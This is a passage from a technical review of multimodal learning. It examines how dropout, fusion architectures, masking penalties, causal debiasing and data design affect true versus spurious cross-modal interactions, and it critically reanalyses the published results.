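### Dropout when the interaction is real

Dropout weakens real and accidental interactions of the same order equally, so the best dropout rate should fall as the true order rises. To test this, Lengerich and colleagues took a collection of documents sorted into 20 classes and added k random numbers between 0 and 1 to each document. They also added a 21st class, which was the correct label whenever all k numbers exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one added number to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three.

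The trend is weaker than it appears from these figures. For k = 2, rates of 0.25 and 0.375 both gave 40 percent accuracy. For k = 3, rates of 0.125 and 0.25 both gave 41 percent, though the paper's table marks 0.25 as the best. The tasks also differ in class balance as well as in the order of the rule, since the new class applies to half of the documents when k = 1 but only an eighth when k = 3. Like the "happy" rule, the new class does not strictly require an interaction, because an additive model can give one point for each number above 0.5 and apply a threshold.

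The best dropout rate was zero on a large dataset of bicycle hire in New York, where demand depends on real interactions between hourly, daily and weekly cycles. Networks with high dropout rates predicted new data worse. This is better evidence that dropout can worsen predictions when interactions are real, although a large dataset also needs less protection against overfitting.

Another experiment used artificial targets, each meant to contain effects of only one order. The "pair" target was sin(x₁)cos(x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The cosine only varies between 0.54 and 1 over that range, so x₁ alone explains about 97 percent of the target's variance. The target is therefore almost entirely a single-input effect by Lengerich and colleagues' definition. Their "three-way" target, sin(x₁)cos(x₂)x₃, is likewise mostly an interaction between x₁ and x₃. The networks with little dropout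 overfitted badly through high-order interactions, but the experiment provides little evidence about how dropout affects true three-way interactions.

The drawback is clearer when dropout stays on while a trained network makes predictions. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks to predict the product of k yes-or-no inputs, with enough data that the networks became confident for every k they tested. With dropout on, predictions from a single input hardly changed, but the networks became very uncertain about products of four inputs.

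### Dropping whole modalities

Modality dropout removes all of a modality's inputs at once. If training drops each modality independently with probability q, the inputs to a rule that uses two modalities are all present with probability (1 − q)², however many inputs the rule has. For a rule within one modality, the probability is 1 − q. The table shows how often a rule's inputs are all present when p and q are both 0.5.

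| Rule uses | Input dropout | Modality dropout |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 50% | 50% |
| Two words | 25% | 50% |
| One word and one image feature | 25% | 25% |
| Two words and two image features | 6.25% | 25% |

Modality dropout therefore biases a model against combining modalities, whatever the order of the combination. It weakens the accidental link between "great" and a brick wall, but it equally weakens the real cue, the mismatch between words and face. It also favours unimodal shortcuts. If canned laughter marks every sarcastic clip, the model receives the laughter in half of the training steps but receives words and face together in only a quarter.

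It could still help against greedy learning, because when training removes the easy modality, the network can reduce its errors only by using the other one.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Pairs Miss for Higher-Order Multimodal Alignment*, tested how models perform when training examples lack whole modalities. In their task, a caption names two things in different languages, such as "pomme" and "Fisch", and speech in one of those languages shows which picture is meant, so both caption and speech are necessary. A model that compares modalities only in pairs can narrow the choice to two pictures, so it should be right about half the time.

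| Model | All training examples complete | 10% complete | 1% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 47.5% | 47.2% | 46.9% |
| Symile, which multiplies all three | 93.8% | 89.0% | 47.9% |

Symile lost only about five points when 10 percent of the examples were complete, but it learned almost nothing beyond the pairs when only 1 percent were. If all three modalities are missing equally often, each is present 46 percent of the time in the first case and 22 percent in the second. Modality dropout at the same rates would probably do less damage, because it removes different modalities at each step, so every example would sometimes be complete.

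### Single modalities first

Another approach lets a model use interactions only for what the modalities cannot explain separately. Wörtwein, Sheeber and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Additive Fusion*, split the prediction into three parts:

ŷ = ŷ_uni + ŷ_bi + ŷ_tri

The first part adds one score per modality. The second adds one score per pair of modalities, and the third uses all three together. This structure alone does not separate the effects, because a network that receives two modalities can also learn what each shows by itself. The training loss therefore puts the simple part first. For two modalities it is

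L(y, ŷ_uni) + L(y, [ŷ_uni] + ŷ_bi)

where y is the correct label. The brackets mean that the second term treats ŷ_uni as fixed, so it can train only ŷ_bi.

The "happy" rule assigns 1 to positive words with a smile and 0 to everything else. If all four cells are equally common, the additive part that minimizes squared error is 0.75 for the happy cell, 0.25 for each mixed cell and −0.25 for negative words with a frown. The remainder, which ŷ_bi learns, is +0.25 in the two matching cells and −0.25 in the two mixed ones. The additive part would fit the cheerfulness table exactly, leaving no remainder.

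Wörtwein and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks from six datasets, mostly about emotion and sentiment. They also tried a sequential version, which finishes training the additive part before starting on the next. The table gives average scores on held-out data, which combine correlations, accuracies and AUC.

| Training method | Average score | After removing the interaction parts |
|---|---|---|
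| One network for all modalities | 0.588 | |
| All three parts trained jointly | 0.589 | |
| Sequential version | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Additive part first, within each step | 0.599 | 0.587 |

The interactions added 0.012 on new data, so they were not all accidental. The improvement over joint training was similarly small and statistically significant on only two of the ten tasks. The sequential version, which enforces the order most strictly, gained nothing, so the order alone probably does not explain the improvement. Wörtwein and colleagues suggest that the separate loss on single modalities may also have helped.

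The researchers also compared the model with human judgement. Crowd workers rated the emotions in 100 clips, first from the transcript, the silent video or muffled sound alone, and then from everything together. A weighted sum of the separate ratings explained 85 percent of the variance in the full ratings. The model's interaction parts were slightly larger on clips where this sum predicted the full ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.20 for how pleasant the emotion was, but the researchers found no significant correlation for how intense it was.

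Fitting single modalities first does not remove chance interactions. In the brick-wall example, the additive part misclassifies exactly the eight clips with both "great" and a wall, so the interaction part can still learn the accidental combination. The method can also suppress a true interaction. If the additive part is flexible enough to memorise the training labels, as in the XOR-cluster theorem, no training error remains for the interaction part to learn from.

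### Training the remainder directly

Zhang and colleagues showed how easily a network can fail to learn a rare interaction that it is able to represent. Their models learn by choosing, from a set of options, the item that belongs with two given items. Most wrong options match neither given item, so the model can reject them by comparing items in pairs. As a result, the part of the model that handles all three modalities together receives almost no learning signal.

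CHORD trains a pairwise model and a residual that multiplies features of all three modalities. It trains the residual only against decoys, which are wrong options that the pairwise model scores as plausible. In one version of the caption task, only one training example in ten required all three modalities. On test examples that did, the residual reached 66.9 percent accuracy with ordinary wrong options and 89.6 percent with decoys.

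Gains on real data were smaller. On MUStARD, the sarcasm dataset, the models had to find a clip's missing modality from the other two. The residual raised the share of correct items among the top ten from 61.2 to 64.4 percent. It added 1.5 points on a humour detection dataset and at most 0.3 on two sentiment datasets.

Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *SynCo*, also train on a remainder, but without labels and on the model's internal representation. An encoder produces a representation Z from both modalities, and Z₁ and Z₂ from each modality with the other masked. A linear function P then predicts Z from Z₁ and Z₂:

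Z_res = Z − P(Z₁, Z₂)

An extra loss makes the remainders similar for two altered versions of the same example and dissimilar for different examples. P is linear, so its prediction is a sum of one part per modality and cannot contain an interaction. The loss therefore pushes the encoder to learn combinations, whereas dropout makes them harder to learn.

In the main test, each example was a pair of images. The researchers matched each of ten textures with one of ten colours. In every pretraining pair, one image had a texture and the other had its matching colour. A simple classifier then had to predict from the learned representation whether new pairs also followed this matching.

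| Representation given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Z₁ and Z₂ | 50.0% |
| Linear prediction of Z | 50.0% |
| Z | 77.6% |
| Remainder | 87.2% |

CoMM, the method the researchers added this loss to, reached 71.6 percent on its own. The texture of the first image could also be predicted from the remainder with 57.4 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 10 percent, so the remainder is not purely an interaction. A linear prediction misses anything that depends nonlinearly on one modality. When the researchers replaced P with a four-layer Transformer, accuracy from the remainder fell to 62.0 percent, because P could now compute the interaction and remove it.

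The matching of textures and colours is an arbitrary feature of the pretraining data, so a high score shows that SynCo learns such regularities well, including any that would not hold in data from another source. On four real classification tasks, average accuracy rose from 64.4 to 67.3 percent. SynCo also captured information from single modalities better than CoMM did, so interactions may account for only part of this gain.

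Another method in the comparison, InfMasking, hides random parts of the features during fusion and reached 76.1 percent on the matching task, also above CoMM. This result is consistent with the argument that dropout weakens interactions, because InfMasking trains the masked representation to agree with the complete one, which makes the complete combination part of the training target. Masking can therefore strengthen or weaken interactions, depending on what the network is trained to produce from the masked input.

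### Tensor fusion and its low-rank version

Tensor fusion gives a model every possible product of features from different modalities. Zadeh, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Tensor Fusion Network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, represented language with 128 numbers and face and voice with 32 each. They appended a 1 to each list and multiplied every entry of each list by every entry of the other two. The 1s ensure that the result also contains single features and pairs. It has 129 × 33 × 33 = 140,481 entries:

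| Entries | Number |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Single features | 192 |
| Products of two modalities | 9,216 |
| Products of three modalities | 131,072 |

The next layer has 128 units, each with a weight for every entry, which makes about 18 million weights. The dataset, CMU-MOSI, has 2,199 clips of people reviewing films.

Low-rank fusion, which Liu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Low-rank Multimodal Fusion with Modality-Specific Factors*, introduced, builds these weights from much shorter lists. Each output becomes a sum of r products:

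h = Σᵢ (aᵢ·z_language)(bᵢ·z_face)(cᵢ·z_voice), for i = 1 to r

Here each z is a modality's list of features with a 1 appended, and each bracket is a weighted sum of one modality's features. With r = 4, the same layer needs 4 × (129 + 33 + 33) × 128 = 99,840 weights, or 180 times fewer. Liu and colleagues also print a formula that adds before multiplying, which would reduce the rank to one for any r, but in practice they correctly multiplied first.

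The number r limits the rank of the weights, roughly the number of independent combinations they contain. The sarcasm table needs only one product, words times face, and so does the accidental pair of "great" and a wall. Ten accidental pairs, each with its own word and image feature, would need a rank of ten. So a model with a low rank can still learn one chance interaction, but the rank limits how many unrelated ones it can store. A low rank can also exclude a true rule. A model needs a rank of ten to output exactly 1 when one of ten words names the object in view and 0 otherwise, although fewer products may be enough if a threshold is then applied to the output.

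Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of fusion on held-out clips from speakers who were not in the training data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Measure | Full tensor | Low rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI, sentiment | 1,284 | accuracy | 73.9 | 76.4 |
| IEMOCAP, emotions | 6,373 | average F1 for four emotions | 79.0 | 83.1 |
| POM, speaker traits | 600 | accuracy | 31.6 | 42.8 |

The low-rank model did better than the full-tensor model on all three datasets, with the largest gain on the smallest one. It had about 1.1 million parameters, compared with 12.5 million for the full-tensor model. On CMU-MOSI, a very low rank was enough, and results became less stable as the rank increased. These findings fit the idea that the full tensor learns chance interactions. But Liu and colleagues do not report training scores, so the full tensor may instead have been harder to train.

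The results of Zadeh and colleagues point the other way. They removed parts of the tensor and measured accuracy on held-out clips, again with new speakers:

| Parts of the tensor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language features only | 74.8% |
| Single features and pairs | 75.3% |
| Single features, pairs and triples | 77.1% |

Adding the triples raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about 40 clips, whereas it should have lowered accuracy if they had mainly produced chance interactions. The researchers observed little risk of overfitting. They think this is because the tensor's entries are easy to interpret and therefore easy for later layers to use. But the next layer had to learn 18 million weights from fewer than 1,800 training clips, and dropout and weight decay may have limited overfitting. The full tensor's accuracy also differs by 3.2 points between the two papers, which divided the data differently,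 so neither comparison on CMU-MOSI is strong evidence.

CHORD's residual is also a low-rank product, and Zhang and colleagues varied its rank. With ranks above the default of 128, the model slightly overfitted the small MUStARD dataset. In the caption task where one example in ten required all three modalities, accuracy depended more on a high enough rank.

### Simple interactions from a single source

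The pairing of the barman's "great" with a brick wall is a second-order interaction, like the true mismatch between words and face. Dropout weakens both by the same factor, no single modality can explain either, and both have rank one. A bias towards simple rules therefore does not favour the mismatch over the pairing with the wall, and neither do more clips from the same studio.

Few of these trials changed the conditions enough to expose a spurious interaction. CMU-MOSI's splits by speaker would reveal an interaction tied to one reviewer, but not one shared by everyone who reviews films on YouTube. In the kitchen experiment, dropout and weight decay each raised accuracy in unseen kitchens by less than one point.

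Zhang and colleagues tested a change of source by training models to find videos from captions on one general collection, then testing them on cooking videos without further training. CHORD's residual added 0.4 points on the original collection and 0.1 on the cooking videos, neither clearly different from zero. Four other methods that score all three modalities together beat the pairwise model by 0.3 to 1.0 points on the original collection but trailed it by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the cooking videos. Source-specific interactions would produce this pattern. However, three of the four methods did no better than the pairwise model on examples that required all three modalities, so something other than interactions may have caused their losses on the cooking videos.

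A bias towards simplicity can favour the wrong rule. Suppose sarcasm depends on the words, the face and what has just happened, so the true interaction is of order three. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 then leaves 12.5 percent of the true rule's effect, but 25 percent of the effect of the barman's rule, which is of order two.

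## Trials of training penalties and of data design

Other remedies add a penalty based on the model's predictions or features, or change the training examples, without restricting the form of the interaction. Yarici and AlRegib's entropy penalty in the kitchen experiment is an example of the first kind.

### A penalty for confidence without one modality

Kontras and colleagues designed a penalty called SynIB to make networks learn interactions that they would otherwise miss. If an answer depends on two modalities together, hiding one of them should leave the model unsure. Training therefore works as follows:

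1. The model predicts the label from the intact inputs, and the ordinary loss penalises its errors.
2. The procedure masks one modality by replacing some of its features with random noise, and the model predicts again. The procedure then does the same with the other modality.
3. The penalty grows with the model's confidence in the masked predictions, whether they are right or wrong.

For two modalities, the loss on one example is

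L = −log q(y | x₁, x₂) + λ [D(q(· | x̃₁, x₂) ‖ r) + D(q(· | x₁, x̃₂) ‖ r)]

Here q is the probability the model gives a label, x̃ is a masked input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a prediction is from a reference r, usually equal probabilities for all labels. With two labels, D is 0 when the model gives each label 50 percent, 0.37 when it gives one label 90 percent, and 0.64 when it gives one label 99 percent.

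The researchers compared three ways of choosing which features to replace:

- The ideal mask replaces exactly the numbers that encode the interaction. It works only on artificial data, where researchers know which numbers those are.
- The random mask replaces each feature with a fixed probability, which was 50 percent in the rare-interaction task.
- The learned mask finds the smallest set of features without which a single-modality classifier fails. It keeps those features and replaces the rest, so that mainly unimodal cues remain.

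The table shows the results on the two artificial tasks from the earlier experiments. In the rare-interaction task, one example in ten required both modalities. In the misleading-cue task, one modality contained a shortcut that was absent from the test data.

| Training | Rare interaction: new examples that require both modalities | Misleading cue, correlation 1.0: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 50% | 50% |
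| Penalty, random mask | 87% | 68% |
| Penalty, learned mask | 89% | 83% |
| Penalty, ideal mask | 91% | 100% |

In the misleading-cue task, ordinary fusion also had a learning rate about 33 times higher and a weight decay 100 times stronger than the penalised networks. Those settings may explain some of its disadvantage there, but they can't explain the differences between the masks.

A network that recognises a training example from the random numbers in one modality will stay confident when the other modality is masked. The penalty discourages this kind of memorising by raising the training loss when the network stays confident. This could explain why the penalised networks learned the true rule, whether or not ordinary fusion had memorised the examples in that way.

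The penalty also conflicts with the ordinary loss on examples where one modality is enough. In the rare-interaction task, the numbers that the ideal mask replaces were already noise in 90 percent of the examples. If the network can't tell the masked copies of these examples from the originals, its best compromise at the strength used, λ = 10, is to give the right label a probability of about 52 percent. Its answers would still be correct, but its probabilities would be a poor guide to how certain it should be. For the irony clips, Kontras and colleagues used a milder version in which r is the prediction from the unmasked modality alone, so the model can be as confident as that modality justifies.

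### How much of the gain comes from noise

Masking also adds noise to the training data, and noise can reduce overfitting by itself. The random mask came within two points of the learned one on the rare interaction, although it does not target any particular inputs. Six numbers in each modality encode the hidden bit, and a 50 percent mask replaces all six only once in 64 times, so part of the signal usually survives. The random mask therefore also penalises some answers that rely on the correct interaction. Its success suggests that noise and lower confidence account for much of the gain in this task. The choice of mask mattered more in the misleading-cue task, where the random mask was 15 points behind the learned one.

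As a control to test the noise explanation, Kontras and colleagues added masked copies of the examples to the training data, kept the original labels and used only the ordinary loss. This helped little, especially when many examples required both modalities, so exposure to masked inputs is not enough.

The control is not neutral, however, because it trains the network to predict the label even when a mask hides one of the two bits and the other bit gives no information about the label. A better comparison would penalise confidence on intact inputs. If that penalty worked as well as SynIB, the masks would be unnecessary.

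In *InfMasking*, Wen, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the opposite training target to SynIB. When labels are available, they train the fused representation of a masked input to match the correct class, so the model should still reach the answer when parts of the input are missing. They report better predictions, higher estimates of synergy and higher interaction shares measured by InterSHAP. If opposite targets both increase the use of interactions, the random masking that both methods use may be part of the reason. The evidence is not fully comparable, because spurious interactions can also raise the interaction share, whereas Kontras and colleagues measured accuracy on a known rule.

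### Which interactions the penalty favours

SynIB discourages unimodal shortcuts. If canned laughter marks every sarcastic clip, a model that relies on the laughter will stay confident when the picture is masked, and SynIB penalizes that confidence.

SynIB's penalty does not discourage the barman's rule. Neither the word "great" nor a brick wall reveals sarcasm on its own in that studio, so the predictions of a model that uses the pair become uncertain as soon as either is hidden. The penalty is no larger for this model than for one that compares words with facial expression. The same is true of a model that uses an accidental pair. SynIB therefore favours interactions of any kind over unimodal cues, and only the ordinary loss and the noise from masking can favour one interaction over another.

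The mismatch between one actor's face and another's voice in the irony clips is a possible example. A network cannot detect this mismatch from the face or voice alone, so the penalty would encourage it to learn the mismatch. SynIB raised the F1 score for irony from 6.4 to 16.3 when 1.7 percent of the clips were ironic, and from 18.3 to 21.7 at 8.3 percent. At 16.7 percent, SynIB scored 35.3 against 39.7 for ordinary fusion, but at 33.3 percent it scored 53.0 against 50.0.

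Researchers could test this point directly by replacing the six numbers in the misleading-cue task with another pair of hidden bits, one in each modality. In training, these bits would differ whenever the label is 1, but in testing they would have no connection with the label. Nothing in SynIB favors the true pair over this one. Kontras and colleagues acknowledge that a model that integrates modalities better can still inherit biases from its training data and fail under distribution shift.

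### Examples that every single-modality model gets wrong

On natural data, Kontras and colleagues measured accuracy on the test examples that every single-modality model had answered incorrectly, which they call the synergy subset. The table shows the results for humour detection (UR-Funny), sarcasm detection (MUStARD) and Hateful Memes.

| Dataset | Share of test examples in the subset | Ordinary fusion | Best method other than SynIB | SynIB, random mask | SynIB, learned mask |
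|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-Funny | 11.6% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 15.4% | 22.8% |
| MUStARD | 12.7% | 25.4% | 45.1% | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Hateful Memes | 26.5% | 33.8% | 45.9% | 48.9% | 47.0% |

SynIB beat the best other method by 3.6 points on UR-Funny, 7.8 on MUStARD and 3.0 on Hateful Memes. Kontras and colleagues credit all three gains to the learned mask, but the gain on Hateful Memes came from the random mask. The learned mask gained only 1.1 points on that dataset.

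All three tasks have two answers, so random guessing would score 50 percent on the subset, and only one score in the table is higher. The multimodal models mostly repeat the mistakes of the single-modality models, so anything that makes them follow the single-modality models less closely will move their scores towards 50 percent, even if they learn no cross-modal interaction.

The subset also depends on which single-modality models the researchers trained. On MUStARD, the best method other than SynIB was an ensemble that averages the predictions of single-modality models. When there are two labels and every model gives the correct one a probability below 50 percent, the average is also below 50 percent, so an ensemble of the models that defined the subset would have scored zero. This ensemble scored 45.1 percent, so it must have used different models. Other single-modality models can evidently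 label many of these clips correctly, so those clips do not require a cross-modal interaction. MUStARD also has only 690 clips, of which at most 88 can be in the subset, so the 7.8-point gain is at most seven clips.

Accuracy on the whole test set shows whether a gain on the subset comes with losses on other examples. On MUStARD, accuracy rose from 57.5 percent with ordinary fusion to 64.1 percent with the learned mask. The subset accounts for about 3.5 of those 6.6 points, so other clips improved too. On Hateful Memes, accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.0 percent. The subset alone would have added 3.5 points, so losses on the remaining memes took away about 0.9. On UR-Funny, accuracy rose only 0.4 points, to 62.7 percent, which is below the 63.6 percent that one of the balancing methods reached.

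### Subtracting the simplest features

Several other methods try to remove confounded information from the fused representation. A confounder is an outside variable that affects both of the correlated variables, like the bar set where both the brick wall and the sarcastic barman appear.

*Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, from 2023, assumes that spurious features are the simplest ones that predict the labels. Its stronger method, TE-D, starts with a trained model and compresses its features into a shorter list. A classifier keeps the list predictive of the label, while another term in the loss reduces the number of bits needed to describe it:

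R(Z, ε) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ)

Z contains a list of d numbers for each of n examples, and ε is the precision with which someone could reconstruct the lists. R is small when the lists vary in few directions. This term concentrates features in fewer directions so that only simple information survives, whereas the kitchen penalty of Yarici and AlRegib spreads them over more. TE-D treats these concentrated features as the confounder and subtracts them from the original features.

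The researchers tested the method on LXMERT, the Transformer for images and text that Hessel and Lee had also examined. On VQA-CP, where the usual answers differ between training and testing, accuracy rose from 41.2 to 43.4 percent. On GQA-OOD, a test with separate scores for common and rare answers, it rose from 54.6 to 56.8 percent. Accuracy on ordinary GQA questions hardly changed, rising from 59.8 to 59.9 percent.

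Adding TE-D to a method that removes unimodal biases also raised its VQA-CP score by 0.7 points. The researchers attribute the gain to removing biases from cross-modal interactions, but the other method may have left some unimodal bias for TE-D to remove. The compressed features mainly predicted the most frequent answers. These made up 0.34 percent of the answer vocabulary but covered about 67 percent of the training questions, and they matched the usual answers for each type of question. A question-only shortcut would produce the same pattern.

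The assumption fits a shortcut such as canned laughter, which is simpler than the mismatch between words and face. It doesn't help with the barman's rule, which is as simple as the mismatch. If the valid cue is the simplest one, for example when positive words alone make a clip cheerful, the method may subtract that cue.

### Separating causal features from shortcuts

Two methods from 2025 are based on a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention*, assume that an unobserved confounder Z affects both the fused representation M and the label Y. The formula gives the effect of M without the confounding:

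P(Y | do(M)) = Σ_z P(Y | M, z) P(z)

For example, let M be the word "great" and let Z be whether the scene takes place in the bar. Suppose 20 percent of clips come from the bar, where "great" is always sarcastic, and 40 percent of the other clips with "great" are sarcastic. The adjusted probability of sarcasm is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 for every clip with "great", whether or not it takes place in the bar. The adjustment therefore removes the interaction between the word and the bar. It would also remove a true interaction if someone mistook part of it for the confounder.

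The formula requires knowledge of Z, which these datasets do not record. The method, MMCI, therefore uses learned features as a substitute:

1. It links words, video frames and segments of sound, both within and between modalities. Each link has a "causal" weight and a "shortcut" weight that add up to one.
2. It trains the features from the causal weights to predict the sentiment.
3. It trains the features from the shortcut weights to give every label the same probability.
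4. It adds shortcut features from other clips to the causal features and trains the model to predict the right label anyway.

The third step undermines the purpose. A confounder creates a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data, but the loss pushes all such information out of the shortcut features. The barman's rule predicts the training labels well, so by this standard it belongs with the causal features. The remaining "shortcut" information does not predict the label, and mixing it between clips trains the model not to use irrelevant features. That could reduce reliance on chance patterns, but it doesn't discourage the model from using a source-specific interaction. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint can't guarantee a perfect separation and may suppress useful information.

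Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding*, apply similar training to the whole fused representation. Their method, CaMIB, first compresses each modality to remove information that does not help predict the label. It then divides the fused representation into causal and shortcut parts, and pulls the causal part towards a summary that a self-attention layer computes from all modalities. They call this summary an instrumental variable, which in statistics means a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. Here it has to be related to the causal features and unrelated to the shortcuts. But the attention layer computes the summary from the same clips, so it can include shortcuts, such as the brick wall, as easily as causal features, such as the face.

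Both methods did better than ITHP, a fusion model that uses the same pretrained language model, on the standard CMU-MOSI test and on a version with a distribution shift. The figures are each model's accuracy in telling positive reviews from negative ones.

| Method | Standard test | Shifted test | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITHP | 88.2% | 81.3% | 6.9 |
| MMCI | 89.3% | 83.3% | 6.0 |
| CaMIB | 89.8% | 84.4% | 5.4 |

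Under the shift, MMCI's advantage over ITHP grew from 1.1 to 2.0 points, and CaMIB's grew from 1.6 to 3.1. This supports the claim that the methods reduce reliance on some shortcuts. But the shifted test mainly changes which words go with which sentiment, as the MMCI paper acknowledges, so it largely tests unimodal shortcuts. On the standard test, removing MMCI's links between modalities lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, while no longer treating the links within each modality separately lowered it by 3.8. This also suggests that MMCI's benefit comes mainly from how it handles single modalities.

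The main evidence about cross-modal shortcuts is one clip with a sentiment score of −2.4. ITHP predicted its sentiment correctly from the words alone but incorrectly from all three modalities, while MMCI predicted −1.8. An additive model could make the same error as ITHP if misleading scores from the face and voice outweighed the score from the words.

MMCI also did best when the researchers trained models on CMU-MOSI and tested them on the larger CMU-MOSEI, and when they swapped the two datasets. It beat an earlier causal method by 0.9 and 1.3 points. This is a real change of dataset, although both consist mainly of online videos and follow the same labelling rules.

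### Testing a decomposition on new classes

In DMIL, a method by Yang and colleagues, the network itself separates redundant, unique and synergistic information. It divides each modality's features into a part that predicts the label on its own and a remainder. It then splits the predictive parts into what the modalities share and what is unique to each, and fuses the two remainders into a synergy part. The output is a weighted sum of the predictions from all the parts, with weights that can differ between examples.

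The remainders are likely to contain the features that form a chance interaction. In the example of eight accidental clips, neither "great" nor the brick wall predicts sarcasm alone, so both belong in the remainders, and the synergy part can learn to predict sarcasm from the pair.

Yang and colleagues tested generalisation by training networks on some of the classes in a dataset and measuring how well the networks' features distinguished unseen classes. They used Kinetics-Sounds, which contains clips of human actions, and CREMA-D, the clips of acted emotions that Kontras and colleagues had turned into irony clips.

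| Method | Kinetics-Sounds, new classes | CREMA-D, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 52.95 | 67.11 |
| Ensemble of single-modality models | 53.65 | 71.88 |
| DMIL | 56.04 | 72.53 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that learning interactions explicitly avoids overfitting to correlations specific to the training data. However, the ensemble, which has no cross-modal interaction, achieved 4.8 points of DMIL's 5.4-point gain over joint training on CREMA-D. On Kinetics-Sounds it achieved only 0.7 of 3.1 points, so DMIL's design contributed more there. The test also covers new classes but not new conditions, since the clips come from the same collection, and it can't show whether a spurious rule for a training class would fail elsewhere.

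In visual question answering, Yang and colleagues measured the share of all questions that a model answered correctly and both single-modality models got wrong. This share was zero for the ensemble, as it should be. Compared with joint training, DMIL raised the share from 9.48 to 11.44 percent on VQA v2, and from 7.53 to 9.69 percent on CLEVR, which has computer-generated pictures of simple objects. But total accuracy on CLEVR rose by only 0.43 points, because DMIL lost about 1.7 points on questions that at least one single-modality model could answer.

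### Balanced pictures and altered memes

Changing the data can stop a shortcut from working without any assumption about how the network represents it. VQA v2 does this by pairing questions with two similar pictures that have different answers. A model given only the question must give the same answer for both pictures, so it will get at least one wrong.

Pairing each question with two pictures that call for different answers weakens rules based on the question alone, but leaves rules that combine the question and the picture. For example, "What sport is this?" could come with one picture of tennis and another of baseball. A model can get both right by looking for a racket or a bat. To break the tennis rule, a pair would need a racket in both pictures but tennis in only one. Dancette and colleagues found their million rules combining questions and objects in a dataset balanced this way.

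Hateful Memes contains a similar device. For many hateful memes, its developers added a version with another picture or another caption that made the meme harmless. When a meme has both versions, three of the four combinations are in the data:

| | Original picture | Replacement picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original caption | hateful | harmless |
| Replacement caption | harmless | not included |

Neither the original caption nor the original picture is enough to identify the hateful meme. But this table has the same form as the "happy" rule, so it doesn't require a cross-modal interaction. An additive model would be unable to fit the pattern only if the fourth combination were also hateful.

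The altered versions also leave many accidental pairs. Suppose the original caption has ten words, the original picture has 20 recognisable features, and the replacements share none of them. Any rule that pairs one of those words with one of those features fits all three labels, and there are 200 such rules. If the replacement picture differed from the original in only one feature, ten rules would remain. If the replacement caption also differed in only one word, only one rule would remain. Small changes therefore remove far more chance interactions than replacing a whole picture or caption.

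Small edits that don't change the right answer are also useful. Changing the brick wall to a window in the barman's clips, without altering his words or face, would give sarcastic examples that the barman's rule doesn't cover. Adding the wall to sincere clips that contain "great" would give direct counterexamples to the rule. *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* reports a test with edited pictures, in which LXMERT's accuracy on VQA-CP questions fell from 41.2 to 35.0 percent when irrelevant objects were removed, although the right answers were the same. Some of the fall could come from traces left by the editing.

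But someone has to suspect the wall before they can change it, and making such examples takes time and money. The 2023 paper gives these as reasons to prefer methods that work on features, but also states that augmenting or balancing the data is more effective. One of the methods it tested, D-VQA, has a part that works on features and another that works on training samples. The feature part alone scored 43.9 percent on VQA-CP and 37.3 percent on the edited pictures. Both parts together scored 52.4 percent and 44.6 percent.

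### A preference learned from synthetic tasks

A model can also learn from experience with many datasets which kinds of rules tend to hold. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Anything*, trained a model on large numbers of synthetic multimodal tasks. Each task is a small dataset that the model has to learn from:

1. A random program creates a hidden "root" representation for every example. It uses the label to shift some of the root's values.
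2. Further random functions turn parts of the root into two or more modalities. Some information reaches several modalities, and some reaches only one.
3. The model receives part of the dataset with labels, called the context, and predicts the labels of the remaining examples, called queries.
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the queries, and the process continues with other datasets.

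For a real task, the model receives labelled examples as context and predicts new labels without changing its weights. Cui and colleagues report that it was competitive with specialised models on 18 real datasets covering 12 modalities and 11 prediction tasks.

This kind of training discourages chance interactions. An accidental pair fits the context but not the queries, so a model that relies on such pairs makes errors across many tasks. Ideally, the model weighs each rule by how often it is true in the synthetic tasks and how well it fits the context. Suppose a pair of features signals sarcasm in one task out of a million, and in the other tasks the label is a coin toss. Eight sarcastic clips with that pair multiply the odds that it signals sarcasm by 256, to about 1 in 3,900, so the model should ignore it. Fifty such clips would multiply the odds by about 10¹⁵, and the model should use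 it.

The barman's rule passes this test if it occurs in 50 clips. Context and queries come from the same synthetic dataset, so the model never learns that a rule can hold in one source and fail in another. To teach that, the tasks would have to make some relations differ between context and queries, for example by having two features correlate with the label only in the context.

The model's inductive biases also depend on the rules in the synthetic tasks. Because the label enters as a shift in a common root, each modality will often carry some information about it. Additive synergy can still arise. If one modality contains only noise and the other contains the same noise plus the label, subtracting the first from the second reveals the label. A non-additive pattern like the sarcasm table, where neither modality is any use alone, would need an unusual combination of random functions. If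 such patterns are rare in the synthetic tasks, the model will need more labelled examples to recognise one in real data.

### The approaches compared

The approaches used different datasets and different kinds of unseen data, so the sizes of their gains do not rank them.

| Approach | What it assumes | Spurious rules it addresses | Result on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking penalty (SynIB) | A model should be unsure when part of a modality is missing | Unimodal shortcuts and memorising from one modality | 87–91% instead of 50% on new artificial examples that require both modalities; 68–100% instead of 50% after removal of a misleading cue |
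| Causal information minimisation | The simplest predictive features are spurious | Simple shortcuts, mainly frequent answers | 2.2 points more on VQA-CP and on GQA-OOD |
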